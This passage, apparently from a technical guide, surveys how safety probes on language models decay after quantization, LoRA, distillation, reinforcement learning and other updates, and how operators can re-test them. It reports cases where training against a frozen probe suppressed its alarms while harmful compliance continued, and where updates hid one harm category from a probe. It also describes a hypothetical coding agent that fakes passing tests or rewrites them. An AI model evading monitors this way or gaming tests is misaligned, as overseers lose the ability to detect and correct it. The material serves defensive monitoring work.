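The results also don't show that QLoRA is worse than LoRA, because the QLoRA runs used only safety data, while the LoRA figure averages over three kinds of data. The kind of data matters, since the harmful-request monitor lost only 0.017 after privacy training but considerably more after safety training. A fair comparison would use only the LoRA runs trained on safety data.

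None of this undermines the main contrast between quantization and fine-tuning, which appears in both models. The contrast also remains if the synthetic high-stakes monitor is excluded, with big drops in 2.5% of quantized cells, 48% of LoRA cells and 59% of QLoRA cells. Whether it holds for much larger models is unknown.

All four monitors read prompts. In a check of only 12 cells, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes that read the model's responses, compared with 0.030 for probes that read prompts. Monitors for deception or reward hacking have to read responses, so they may decay more than the main results suggest.

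### Probes that survived a change of model

Tsatsos tested heavier updates and found far less damage. The tests used four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. Each base model has two successors, the developer's own instruction-tuned chat model and a distilled reasoning model. DeepSeek made the reasoning models by fine-tuning the base models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its stronger model R1.

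Tsatsos trained each probe on the base model's activations for XSTest prompts, then applied it unchanged to both successors. The table shows the change in AUROC on XSTest prompt types held out from training and on OR-Bench, which was not used in training.

| Base model | Distilled, XSTest | Distilled, OR-Bench | Instruction-tuned, XSTest | Instruction-tuned, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | −0.003 | −0.010 | −0.006 | +0.016 |
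| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.011 | +0.042 | +0.017 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.003 | +0.011 | +0.027 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.010 | −0.015 | +0.006 | +0.011 |

None of the changes is close to a large drop. The XSTest figures are imprecise, and the interval for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B extends down to −0.045. OR-Bench has far more prompts, and all of its intervals stay above −0.03.

AUROC could rise because the successors' activations separated safe and unsafe prompts better than the base models' did. A frozen probe captured only some of that improvement. On OR-Bench, the frozen probe scored about 0.755 for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, while a probe fitted to that model scored 0.815.

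The false alarm rate changed much more than the AUROC. On the distilled models, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming-sounding prompts at their default threshold, up from 29% to 42% on the base models. The ranking of prompts had barely changed, so scores probably rose in general, which would also have raised recall. All four probes would have passed a re-test that measured only AUROC, despite the extra false alarms.

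### Why the two studies differ

Tsatsos and Duan conflict less than their headline results suggest. Tsatsos used XSTest, the same prompt set as Duan's most stable monitor, and both found little loss on it. Nobody has yet tested a personal-data probe on the updates that Tsatsos studied, so we don't know whether it would keep working after them.

The refusal monitor's high starting point cannot explain both results. The probes in Tsatsos's study started lower on both prompt sets, so a substantial loss of separation would have shown up in their AUROC.

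Token position is the explanation with the most direct evidence. Duan's probes read the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, which is part of the chat format, not the user's text. Tsatsos used prompts with no chat format and averaged the activations of the last eight tokens.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared the two kinds of position in six families of open models by moving probes between each base model and its post-trained version. The probes distinguished human-written German texts from AI-written ones. When they averaged activations over the text, the move lowered d′ by an average of at most 0.15 at any depth. When they read the last token of the prompt, just before the model's answer, the average drop in the upper third of the layers was between 0.7 and 1.9. For a probe with a d′ of 2.5, losing 0.15 lowers AUROC from 0.96 to 0.95, while losing 1 lowers it to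 0.86.

This makes token position a plausible cause of the difference but doesn't prove it. Laubrock's prompts ended by asking the model about the property the probe was detecting, and the updates were full post-training rather than LoRA. Many probes on the text were also so accurate that a small loss would have been hidden. On short chat messages, where a loss would have been visible, it stayed at or below 0.16. Position alone can't explain Duan's results, since the refusal monitor read the same last token as the others and kept working.

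Layer choice looks less important. Tsatsos picked layers that worked well on the training prompts, while Duan gave equal weight to six fixed layers, including weak ones. But Tsatsos also ran a simpler probe at every layer of every model, and the largest average drop on XSTest was 0.030, so the choice of layer did not hide any big drops on that prompt set. In Duan's study, LoRA damaged probes at most depths.

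The kind of update may also matter, but neither study tested both kinds on the same model with the same probe. Distillation involves far more training than a typical LoRA run, so the amount of training probably doesn't explain the difference. One guess is that narrow training on a finished chat model disturbs activations in ways that broad post-training of a base model doesn't.

*Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this guess. The researchers trained models on invented documents to give them odd traits, then tested how well truth probes fitted to the original chat models separated statements about real things from statements about fictional ones. On Qwen3-14B, AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 when they trained the chat model directly, but only to 0.75 when they trained the base model and added the resulting weight changes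 to the chat model. On Llama-3.3-70B, AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.82 with the first method and 0.83 with the second.

The route and the model both seem to matter, but these probes are a poor test of decay because the training also made the models treat fictional things as real. A lower score may partly mean that the probe correctly detected this change.

Model size might also explain the differences, but the evidence is mixed. Duan's models have 2 and 7 billion parameters, and the 70-billion-parameter model that Nutter and colleagues tested was steadier than their 14-billion-parameter one. However, Nutter's two models also come from different companies, and the losses in Tsatsos's study show no clear trend with size.

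### Reinforcement learning

The evidence on reinforcement learning is thin and mixed. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos applied the base models' probes to versions trained by reinforcement learning alone. AUROC changed by at most 0.002, but the activations had barely changed either, so the run did not test whether the probes still work after a substantial change in activations.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found that a frozen probe's accuracy fell steadily from 86% to 71% as the developer of Olmo-3-7B trained a version of the model with rewards for working code. The probe identifies which task the prompt has paired with a given name, so it isn't a safety monitor. Accuracy fell only to 79% for probes refitted at each checkpoint, so refitting would have avoided about half of the loss.

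This is one training run, and the paper lists gaps in its released data and code. Another measurement in the paper showed no clear trend for refitted probes. Still, the result shows that reinforcement learning can make a frozen probe stale, so an operator can't exempt this kind of training from re-testing based on the preliminary run.

### Checkpoints from pretraining

Some developers continue pretraining a model and release later checkpoints. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to predict whether a checkpoint will answer a question correctly. The best probe design is a small neural network that reads activations from many layers.

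This probe, fitted to OLMo3-7B at 200,000 training steps, had an AUROC of 0.764 at that checkpoint and 0.751 at the last one. A probe fitted at 1.4 million steps scored 0.778 on the last checkpoint, less than 0.03 higher. On Apertus-8B, a probe fitted at 400,000 steps fell from 0.781 to 0.743 by the end of training. A second design, which adds LoRA matrices to the model and so depends on its exact weights, fell from 0.674 to 0.568 on OLMo3-7B.

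These results provide little evidence about ordinary monitors. The linear probe that Liu and colleagues used as a baseline scored only 0.581 on average, so its score had almost no room to fall. The good results may also come from judging how hard each question is, since hard questions tend to stay hard as the model improves.

One of their own tests fits that suspicion. Adding random noise to a checkpoint's weights cut its true average score from 50% to 29%, but the probe predicted a fall only from 52% to 46%. The probe's AUROC stayed at 0.76, so, as with the distilled models, its ranking held while the level of its scores became misleading.

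### Features that keep their meaning but change their use

Some monitors, such as Tatsat and Shater's tool-risk probes, read the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of raw activations. An autoencoder trained on one version of a model may still work on the next. In *Feature Drift* (2026), Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, then measured how much of the variation in activations the autoencoders failed to reproduce.

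Switching from pretraining text to chat text raised the unexplained share by about 5 percentage points, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3. The total increase was modest, and most of it came from the change in input.

A feature that remains after an update may respond to different inputs. Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 features in Gemma-2-2B that harmful requests activated most strongly relative to harmless ones, first for the base model and then for the chat model. Only five features were on both lists. A monitor that relied on the base model's list could miss much of the chat model's response to harmful requests, even though the autoencoder still reproduced activations fairly well.

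The researchers did not test a frozen monitor. They formatted the two models' prompts differently, which could explain part of the mismatch, and read activations at the last token before the response, where Laubrock found the largest changes. Even so, good reconstruction by an old autoencoder is not enough reason to skip a re-test.

### A rule for each kind of update

In the table, a short check means scoring a small labelled set and a sample of saved harmless traffic at the current threshold. A full re-test repeats all the measurements from before deployment, including those on long inputs and agent sessions. The rule is to test when the evidence is weak, because an unnoticed monitor failure can do more harm than an unnecessary re-test.

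| Update | Rule | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization without further training | Short check | Moderate. Duan found no failures in 840 cells, but tested only two small models. |
| LoRA | Full re-test of every monitor | Good evidence that large losses occur, weak evidence on how often. |
| Merging a LoRA that has already passed | Short check | Good. Separate and merged versions gave almost identical results in 720 pairs of cells. |
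| QLoRA | Full re-test | As for LoRA. The evidence that it is worse is weak. |
| Full fine-tuning on narrow data | Full re-test | By analogy with LoRA. Neither Duan nor Tsatsos tested it. |
| Instruction tuning or distillation from the same base model | Full re-test and a new threshold | Moderate evidence that AUROC survives, for harmful requests only. Tsatsos measured the rise in false alarms on distilled models. |
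| Reinforcement learning | Full re-test | Weak and mixed. Results range from no change to a loss of 15 points of accuracy. |
| Further pretraining | Full re-test | Weak. The probes that lasted were not linear and did not monitor safety. |
| A different base model | Fit a new probe | Moderate. Tsatsos cites Anthropic research in which detection directions carried over between models with the same base but not between bases. |

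If there isn't time to test every monitor, Duan's results suggest starting with those that had the lowest AUROC before the update and those that detect fine details such as personal data. The harmful-request monitor did worse after safety training, which is also a reason to test early any monitor whose subject resembles the new training data. Duan also built a predictor of decay that could help set the order.

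Each re-test should compare the monitor's results with its original results as well as with those from the previous version. Three updates that each lower AUROC by 0.02 would all pass a limit of 0.05 per update, but together they would lower it by 0.06. Losses don't always add up this way. When Nutter and colleagues trained their Qwen models a second time, to conceal the odd traits, the truth probes recovered from 0.65 to 0.75 on one route and from 0.75 to 0.83 on the other.

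## What an update does to a frozen probe

A re-test can show that a frozen probe has become less accurate, but the remedy depends on how the update changed the activations. In a rotation, the model still separates the two classes but along a different direction, which requires a new probe or realignment. In a shift, all activations move together, so every score rises or falls by about the same amount and a new threshold is enough. In a loss, the model represents the distinction less clearly. If the information is gone from a layer's activations, no probe on that layer can recover it.

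### How each change looks in the figures

Suppose a probe's scores for harmful and harmless prompts each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Their averages are 2 apart, and the threshold is midway between them. The table shows how the frozen probe would perform after several possible updates, and the AUROC a refitted probe would reach.

| Change | AUROC, frozen | Recall | False positives | AUROC, refitted |
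|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 84% | 16% | 0.92 |
| Rotation of 30° | 0.89 | 81% | 19% | 0.92 |
| Rotation of 60° | 0.76 | 69% | 31% | 0.92 |
| Shift of −1 | 0.92 | 50% | 2% | 0.92 |
| Shift of +1 | 0.92 | 98% | 50% | 0.92 |
| Loss of half the separation | 0.76 | 69% | 31% | 0.76 |

A shift adds the same amount to both scores in every harmful–harmless pair, so the AUROC stays the same, but the alarms change a great deal. Suppose a service handles 10,000 harmless conversations and 100 harmful ones. Before the update, the monitor raises about 1,670 alarms, of which 84 (5%) are correct. After a shift of −1, it raises about 280, of which 50 (18%) are correct. Anyone reading the alarm log sees fewer alarms and a higher share of real cases, but not that the number of missed harmful conversations has risen from 16 to 50. A shift of +1 is easier to notice because half of all harmless conversations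 set off the alarm.

Rotation and loss of separation both lower the frozen probe's AUROC. In this example, a 60-degree rotation and the loss of half the separation give the frozen probe identical results, so distinguishing them requires a refitted probe.

The rotation figures assume that the point midway between the classes stays on the threshold, but a small rotation can also move that point far from it. Suppose the midpoint lies 20 units from the origin, at right angles to the probe's direction, and an update rotates the whole space by 5 degrees. The gap between the classes along the probe's direction only falls from 2 to 1.99, but the midpoint moves along that direction by 20 × sin 5°, or 1.74. If it moves below the threshold, recall drops from 84% to 23%, while the AUROC is still 0.92.

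### Deriving the two formulas

We can derive the earlier formula linking AUROC to d′, the separation between the classes, in a few steps. Let the harmful and harmless scores have averages μ₁ and μ₀ and the same standard deviation σ, so d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ. The AUROC is the probability that a random harmful score minus a random harmless one is above zero.

That difference also follows a bell curve. Its average is μ₁ − μ₀ = d′σ. The variances of two independent scores add up, so its variance is 2σ² and its spread is σ√2. The average therefore lies d′σ/(σ√2) = d′/√2 spreads above zero, which gives

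AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

In the example d′ is 2, and Φ(1.41) is 0.92.

For the effect of a rotation, let m be the vector from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. The probe multiplies activations by w, so the gap between the average scores is

w·m = |w| |m| cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and m. Now assume that each class forms a round cloud, with the same spread σ in every direction. The scores then have a spread of |w|σ whichever way w points. Dividing the gap by this spread gives

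d′ = (|m|/σ) cos θ

A probe aligned with m has θ = 0 and gets the full separation, |m|/σ. If an update turns m away from the probe by an angle θ, the separation falls to cos θ times that value. A turn of 10 degrees removes only 1.5% of the separation, 30 degrees removes 13%, and 60 degrees removes half. At 90 degrees the probe performs at chance.

If an update moves an activation by a vector v perpendicular to w, then w·v = 0 and the probe's score stays the same. When activations have 4,096 dimensions, 4,095 independent directions are perpendicular to w. An update can therefore move activations a long way without affecting the monitor, so the distance they move is a poor guide to whether the monitor still works.

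### Testing the cosine rule

Tsatsos compared this rule with measurements on the distilled reasoning models, where frozen probes had lost almost no AUROC. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 30 to 35 degrees in all four families. To find what share of the separation each frozen probe kept, Tsatsos converted AUROCs to d′ and divided the frozen probe's d′ by that of a probe fitted to the distilled model.

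| Base model | Rotation | Share predicted by cos θ | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | 82% | 98% ± 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | 82% | 88% ± 19 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | 86% | 92% ± 11 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | 86% | 95% ± 11 |

In every family, the probes kept more of the separation than the rule predicts. One likely reason is that the measured angle is between the old and new m, while w comes from logistic regression and may not point along either. Suppose each activation has three components, and the second and third vary so much from prompt to prompt that a good probe ignores them, leaving w = (1, 0, 0). If an update changes m from (2, 1, 0) to (2, 0, 1), m turns by 37 degrees, and the rule predicts that the probe keeps 80% of the separation. But the probe keeps all of it, because the change in m is perpendicular to w and w·m stays at 2.

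The excess is uncertain, however. The table's margins of error are wide, and Tsatsos notes that they should be even wider because the test folds share most of their training data. On the instruction-tuned models, the share kept was 8 and 4 points above the prediction in two families and 2 and 7 points below it in the other two. The rule seems to be a reasonable first guess but not a reliable lower limit.

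The angle of rotation also poorly predicted which probes had lost accuracy. Across both kinds of successor, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.010 in the five cases where the direction rotated more than 30 degrees. Distillation rotated the safety direction by amounts similar to those for 38 control directions, which Tsatsos built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". The direction for prompt length rotated further than the safety direction in every family.

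Comparing the weights of old and new probes can overstate the effect of an update, because two probes can have different weights and still classify prompts in much the same way. Tsatsos found a cosine of only 0.67 to 0.77 between the old and new weights, or an angle of 39 to 48 degrees, but did not measure how far apart two probes fitted to the same model would be.

### Shifts in trained models

Tsatsos found extra false alarms on distilled models with little change in AUROC, which is what an upward shift in scores would produce. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) documents a downward shift in two models fine-tuned to lower the score of a frozen harmfulness probe. Scores fell for both harmful and harmless replies, and the average harmful reply ended up below the threshold, but the models still complied with many harmful requests. New linear probes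 separated the two kinds of reply about as well as before, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.90 compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. Training a model against a monitor's score can therefore stop the monitor from firing without removing the behaviour it was meant to detect.

### Telling a moved signal from a lost one

To find out whether an update moved a signal or removed it, the operator fits a new probe to the updated model, using the original examples and procedure, and scores both probes on the same test set. The new probe's improvement over the old one estimates how much of the drop in performance came from the signal moving. If some of the drop remains, part of the signal may have been lost.

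Duan refitted probes for 42 of the combinations of model, monitor, update and layer in the study of routine updates, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. At that rate, a probe that had dropped from 0.95 to 0.85 would return to about 0.948. This is good evidence that the fine-tuning in that study mostly moved the signal. It doesn't rule out losses in particular cases, because half of the refitted probes recovered less than the median and the 42 combinations are only a small part of the study.

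If a refitted probe has too few training examples, it will underperform, and the updated model will seem to have lost a signal it still has. Refitting the old model's probe on the same number of examples guards against this mistake. Even then, a poor score doesn't prove that the model has forgotten anything, because a linear probe tests only whether the signal is linearly readable at one layer and token position.

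A refitted probe can do worse than the frozen one on data that neither was trained on. On the OR-Bench prompt set, for example, Tsatsos's frozen probe scored 0.763 on the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while a probe fitted to that model scored 0.735.

The prompts must also stay the same across the comparison. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) examines models adapted through their prompts. A probe fitted under the original prompt had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) between 0.77 and 0.83 under that prompt, but between 0.16 and 0.73 under the adapted prompts. Padding the original prompt to the same length also worsened the probe's performance. If a developer releases new weights with a longer system prompt and re-tests the probe with both, they may wrongly attribute damage from the prompt to the weights.

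### Drift during reinforcement learning

In the reinforcement learning run that Ravulapalli and Chadha followed, the frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A refitted probe scored 0.792, recovering about half of the loss, much less than Duan's median of 98%.

The comparison is loose because these figures are accuracies, not AUROCs, and the probe doesn't read a safety property. The remaining 0.072 may be a real loss of information, since in a related test the model also got worse at recalling which task the prompt had paired with a name, falling from 59% to 51%. But the refitted probes showed no clear decline in that test. Ravulapalli and Chadha say the gap between frozen and refitted probes does not distinguish rotation from loss of information. Both kinds of probe got worse as training went on, so refitting once partway through would not have been enough.

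Most of the change in a model's activations may happen early in training. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems for 600 steps and tracked its activations with a single sparse autoencoder. They fitted it to activations pooled from the original model and all its checkpoints, so that each feature kept the same direction throughout. About 86% of the total increase in feature strength happened in the first 50 steps.

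The features that grew were mainly for formatting, such as line breaks, arithmetic operators and the marks around an answer, while features for the content of the problem tended to weaken. Such training might barely change the output of a safety probe whose direction is nearly perpendicular to these formatting features, but Du and colleagues did not test one.

### Continued training: decay and disappearance

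A frozen probe can fail completely even though the model still holds the information the probe was reading. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports that probes fitted to a model that was still training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps, in all three runs. Realignment restored their accuracy each time without any new labels, so the models had kept the information. The models were small, with at most 160 million parameters, and a large model that has finished training would probably change less in 1,500 steps.

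These failures involved more than rotation. Dingeto tried to undo the change with increasingly flexible mappings, using one stale probe and two probes moved between models trained from different random starting points. A pure rotation recovered about half of the lost accuracy, but recovering nearly all of it required a mapping that could also stretch and skew the activations along 16 to 64 independent directions. Stretching and skewing break the cosine rule's assumption of round clouds because they change the spread of the scores as well as the gap between the averages.

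Dingeto also describes a case where the information did disappear. One component turned a model's activation into a written description, and another tried to rebuild the activation from that description. When Dingeto trained the model to bring its activations closer to the rebuilt versions, the activations lost whatever detail the descriptions had left out. Even freshly fitted probes failed at every training strength tested. The model's ability to predict text did not change, so an ordinary quality check would not have detected the loss.

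That training objective is unusual, but a second experiment used ordinary fine-tuning. Dingeto first trained the 160-million-parameter model Pythia-160M so that linear probes could easily tell whether any of 64 chosen words had appeared in the recent text, then continued fine-tuning without that extra objective. The table gives the average AUROC of newly fitted probes for one group of the chosen words.

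| Fine-tuning steps | Specially trained model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.983 | 0.768 |
| 250 | 0.827 | 0.769 |
| 1,000 | 0.806 | 0.771 |
| 2,000 | 0.789 | 0.770 |

By the formula above, the first 250 steps removed more than half of the separation (d′ fell from about 3.0 to 1.3). Neither a new probe nor realignment could recover it. The signal faded just as much when the fine-tuning text came from the same source as the original training text, which suggests that removing the extra objective was enough to cause the loss. Probes for words outside the chosen set stayed at about 0.80 throughout. The results come from single training runs, but they give a reason to distrust signals that a developer has deliberately trained into a model and then stopped reinforcing.

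Information that a model acquired in its original training may last much longer. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their output. They could still interpret those rules in a prompt, and their internal representations stayed almost unchanged until fine-tuning had run for orders of magnitude more steps. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a bilingual model on one language.

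The two kinds of forgetting also responded differently to the learning rate η, which sets the size of each training step. The time until the behaviour stopped was proportional to 1/η and the time until the representations decayed was proportional to 1/η², so halving the learning rate would double the first and quadruple the second. Luo and colleagues attribute the slow decay to random noise that builds up in the weights over many updates. Penalising movement away from the original weights delayed or prevented the decay.

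This could explain why Duan's refitted probes recovered nearly everything, since a short LoRA run may end long before such decay begins. The explanation is untested for safety probes on large models. If it holds, a model that has stopped misbehaving in tests may still represent the misbehaviour clearly, so an operator cannot tell from a change in behaviour alone whether the probe's signal survives.

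### Which layers move most

Drift varies with depth, but not in the same way for every update. In the run that Du and colleagues studied, the largest change in any feature's average strength was almost five times as great at the last layer as in the first half of the model:

| Layer (of 28, numbered from 0) | 6 | 13 | 20 | 24 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest feature change | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.032 | 0.060 |

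Only the comparison between layers is informative here, because the same paper lists changes of up to 0.81 for single features elsewhere. The pattern makes sense for training that mostly changed how the model formats its answers, since the layers nearest the output affect the next token most directly.

In Duan's results, by contrast, the damage from LoRA was spread over most depths, and QLoRA did the most harm in the middle layers. Tsatsos found that distillation rotated the safety direction at every layer. Moving a probe away from the last layers may give some protection against short reinforcement learning runs, but every layer is affected by at least one of these updates.

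Probes that degrade after one fine-tuning run tend to degrade after another. Of the combinations of monitor, layer and probe in Duan's study that had a big drop in performance after LoRA or QLoRA, about three-quarters had one after both. The two methods shared some training data, which may explain part of the overlap. Still, if a probe on one layer failed after the last fine-tuning run, an operator has good reason to test that layer first after the next one.

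## Detecting silent decay after an update

A re-test can reveal silent decay only if everything except the model stays the same between the runs on the old and new versions. The first step, before the update, is therefore to record how the probe was built.

### Recording what the probe was built for

| Record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact revision of the weights and the configuration file | Two versions with the same name may process text differently |
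| Numerical precision, software version and type of chip | Small numerical differences look like effects of the update |
| Chat template and default system prompt | The model receives different text for the same user message |
| Layer, and how the software numbers layers | The probe reads a neighbouring layer |
| Token positions and pooling rule | The probe reads tokens it never saw in training |
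| Probe weights, and any averages and spreads used to rescale activations | Someone recomputes the rescaling and changes every score |
| Threshold, target false-positive rate and the examples that set it | Nobody can tell whether the threshold has drifted |
| Version of any model that labelled the test set | A new judge changes the labels |

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested linear probes that detect harmful prompts on public updates of open models with up to 9 billion parameters. In seven of the 18 pairs of old and new versions they list, the update changed the model's configuration as well as its weights, for example how the model encodes word order.

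Three updates also changed the text that reached the model. For example, the template for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds a default system message that its predecessor's template lacked. When the probe averaged activations over the user's message, false alarms at least doubled after two of these three updates. When it read the last position of the template instead, false alarms did not double after any of the three and fell by at least half after two. The researchers also chose the layer again for the second test, so token position may not be the only cause of the difference.

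Changing the hardware mattered far less. In a control that covered only one model, moving the unchanged model to a newer type of chip altered its activations at 16 of 17 layers but changed the false-positive rate by at most 0.3% in relative terms.

Layer numbers are easy to get wrong. Tsatsos notes that the list of activations returned by a widely used software library starts with the model's input vectors, taken before any layer has run, and that the last entry has gone through an extra normalisation step. So two engineers who both write "layer 20" may mean different layers.

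If a release changes the template or the software along with the weights, the operator can run the old weights once in the new set-up. Any change in the monitor's scores then comes from the set-up.

### Re-scoring the stored examples

Next, the operator runs the frozen probe on the same labelled examples in both versions of the model, and compares recall and the false-positive rate at the live threshold as well as AUROC. Shire and Kim did this with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old version. The table shows six of their 18 tests. The second column is the false-positive rate after the update divided by the rate before, averaged over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts.

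| Update | False-positive ratio | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Qwen2-7B chat to Qwen2.5-7B chat | 1.0 | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
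| Tulu-3-8B, last training stage | 0.9 | 83% → 81% | 0.987 → 0.987 |

In the first row, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. A service with 10,000 harmless prompts a day would go from about 100 false alarms a day to about 1,500. AUROC fell by only 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 tests, and none of the 18 would have counted as a big drop or a failure under Duan's criteria.

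Testing only on known harmful prompts would have been misleading here, because recall doubled and the monitor would have seemed to improve. Recall rose in all ten tests where the false-positive rate at least doubled. After the Mistral chat update, the scores moved the other way, so false alarms almost disappeared but recall fell by half.

The false-positive rate rose or fell by at least a factor of two in 11 of the 18 tests, but that proportion probably overstates the risk of a routine release. Eight of the 11 changes came from a group of nine tests that mostly replaced a base model with its chat version and gave both models plain text without a chat format. The other nine tests, mostly between chat models or stages of chat training, produced only three such changes, and the text format had also changed in two of them. When Shire and Kim set the threshold for 5% false positives, five of the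 11 changes were less than twofold, so the re-test should use the same threshold as the deployed monitor.

The harmless set needs prompts that sound alarming as well as ordinary ones. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe flagged harmless prompts from its usual dataset 1.2 times as often as before, which an operator might reasonably accept, but it flagged the safe prompts in XSTest, which are written to sound alarming, 2.2 times as often.

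Overall checks can also miss a decline in one category of harm. Shire and Kim trained updates intended to hide one category of harmful prompt from the probe. For one of the three categories they targeted, three of five attempts cut the probe's recall on that category by at least 10 percentage points without triggering a check on overall AUROC or on harmless scores. A check using 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category exposed all three, though the researchers designed it after seeing the attacks and no attacker tried to evade it. Ordinary fine-tuning on one subject could plausibly have a similar effect by accident.

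The last check on stored examples is to fit a reference probe to the new model using the original training examples. This helps show whether the signal the frozen probe relied on has moved or been lost. It can also reveal that the new model's activations have become easier to classify, and that the frozen probe performs worse than a newly fitted one. In all eight of Tsatsos's comparisons, a probe fitted to the successor model did better on XSTest than the base model's probe had done on the base model.

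### Why stored responses are not enough

The stored set remains a fair test for a monitor that reads prompts. It is less reliable for a monitor that reads responses, because the stored responses were on-policy for the old version but are off-policy for the new one.

Suppose the old version of a coding agent used to claim that tests had passed when it had never run them. The new version may instead rewrite the tests until they pass. A probe could still catch 90% of the old false claims and miss most of the new trick. Even where the misbehaviour is the same, the new model may process its own words differently from someone else's. Scoring responses from both versions on both models separates these effects:

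| | Activations from old model | Activations from new model |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's responses | Original test | Re-test on stored responses |
| New model's responses | Effect of the new text alone | Conditions of actual use |

Suppose a monitor's recall was 90% in the original test, 88% when the updated model processed stored responses from the old model, and 70% in actual use. The re-test on stored responses would have missed 18 of the 20 points lost. If recall were also near 70% when the old model processed the updated model's responses, that would suggest the new responses are harder to catch whichever model processes them.

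This is an inference, because none of the update studies discussed here compares a frozen probe's recall on the old version's misbehaviour with its recall on the new version's. The closest evidence is mildly reassuring. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters using labels that depended partly on a lie-detecting probe. To score the trained models' responses, they applied the probe to the original model's activations. When they retrained the probe on the trained model's activations, the measured rate of undetected deception did not change beyond ordinary variation between runs. But they had deliberately kept the trained models close to the original, and the comparison changed only which model processed the responses, since the trained model wrote them in both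 cases.

To collect fresh responses, the operator can run the new version on the scenarios that produced the stored ones. The results need new labels because the model may now respond differently to the same prompt. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, for example, a model asked for a tutorial on making a bomb replied, after training, with a recipe for chicken fajitas, a "bomb dish". An operator who kept the label "harmful" for that reply would record a miss when the monitor correctly didn't flag it.

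The number of runs needed to collect enough positives depends on how often the new version misbehaves. At the 10% rate that Zhang and colleagues found across nine models, 100 positives take about 1,000 runs. Claude Opus 5 had no deceptive runs in 472, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. Even at that rate, 100 positives would take more than 15,000 runs.

Eliciting the behaviour is quicker. Hollinsworth and colleagues prompted the model they were training for a truthful and a deceptive answer to each question, and kept the pairs that a judge model verified. About 90% of questions produced a usable pair. Because these examples are instructed, they have the weakness Luikham measured, and they work better as an early warning than as proof that the monitor still works. If recall has fallen even on lies the model was told to tell, there is little point in waiting for spontaneous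 ones.

### How many examples a re-test needs

Suppose the monitor catches 90 of 100 known positives before the update. A standard 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 83% to 94%. If it then catches 84 of a different 100 after the update, the estimated fall is 6 percentage points, give or take 9, so the result is compatible with no change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85% with two separate sets, the operator would need almost 700 positives in each.

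Scoring the same 100 examples before and after removes much of this noise, because an example that was hard before the update is usually still hard afterwards. Only the examples whose result changed carry information. Let b be the number the monitor caught before and misses now, and c the number it missed before and catches now. The change in recall is

(c − b)/n

and if the update had no overall effect, each changed example would be equally likely to count towards b or c.

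| Recall, same 100 examples | b | c | Chance of a split this uneven with no real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 → 84 | 6 | 0 | 3% |
| 90 → 84 | 7 | 1 | 7% |
| 90 → 84 | 8 | 2 | 11% |

Pairing shrinks the margin of error on the 6-point fall in the first row from 9 points to under 5. If an update makes the monitor lose 6% of the positives and gain 1%, about 220 paired examples give an 80% chance of detecting the fall, while two separate sets would need almost 700 each. To use pairing, the operator has to keep each example's score, not just the totals.

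Pairing also works for the false-positive rate, but it needs a larger set of prompts because false alarms are rare. At a 1% rate, 1,000 harmless prompts produce about ten alarms. If the update adds twelve new alarms and removes two old ones, the rate has doubled, and a split this uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. With 150 harmless prompts, there would be only one or two alarms before the update, and a doubling would add too few to distinguish from chance.

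Fresh responses are harder to pair because the new version writes different text. The operator can still match results by scenario, which removes some of the noise. An operator who re-tests 20 monitors at the 5% significance level should expect about one to show an apparent change per release even when nothing has changed, and can repeat the test for that monitor on new examples before acting.

### Warning signals that need no new labels

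Labelled re-tests take time, so operators may want a warning from data they already have. The most obvious is the alarm rate on live traffic. If a share π of conversations is harmful, then

alarm rate = π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate

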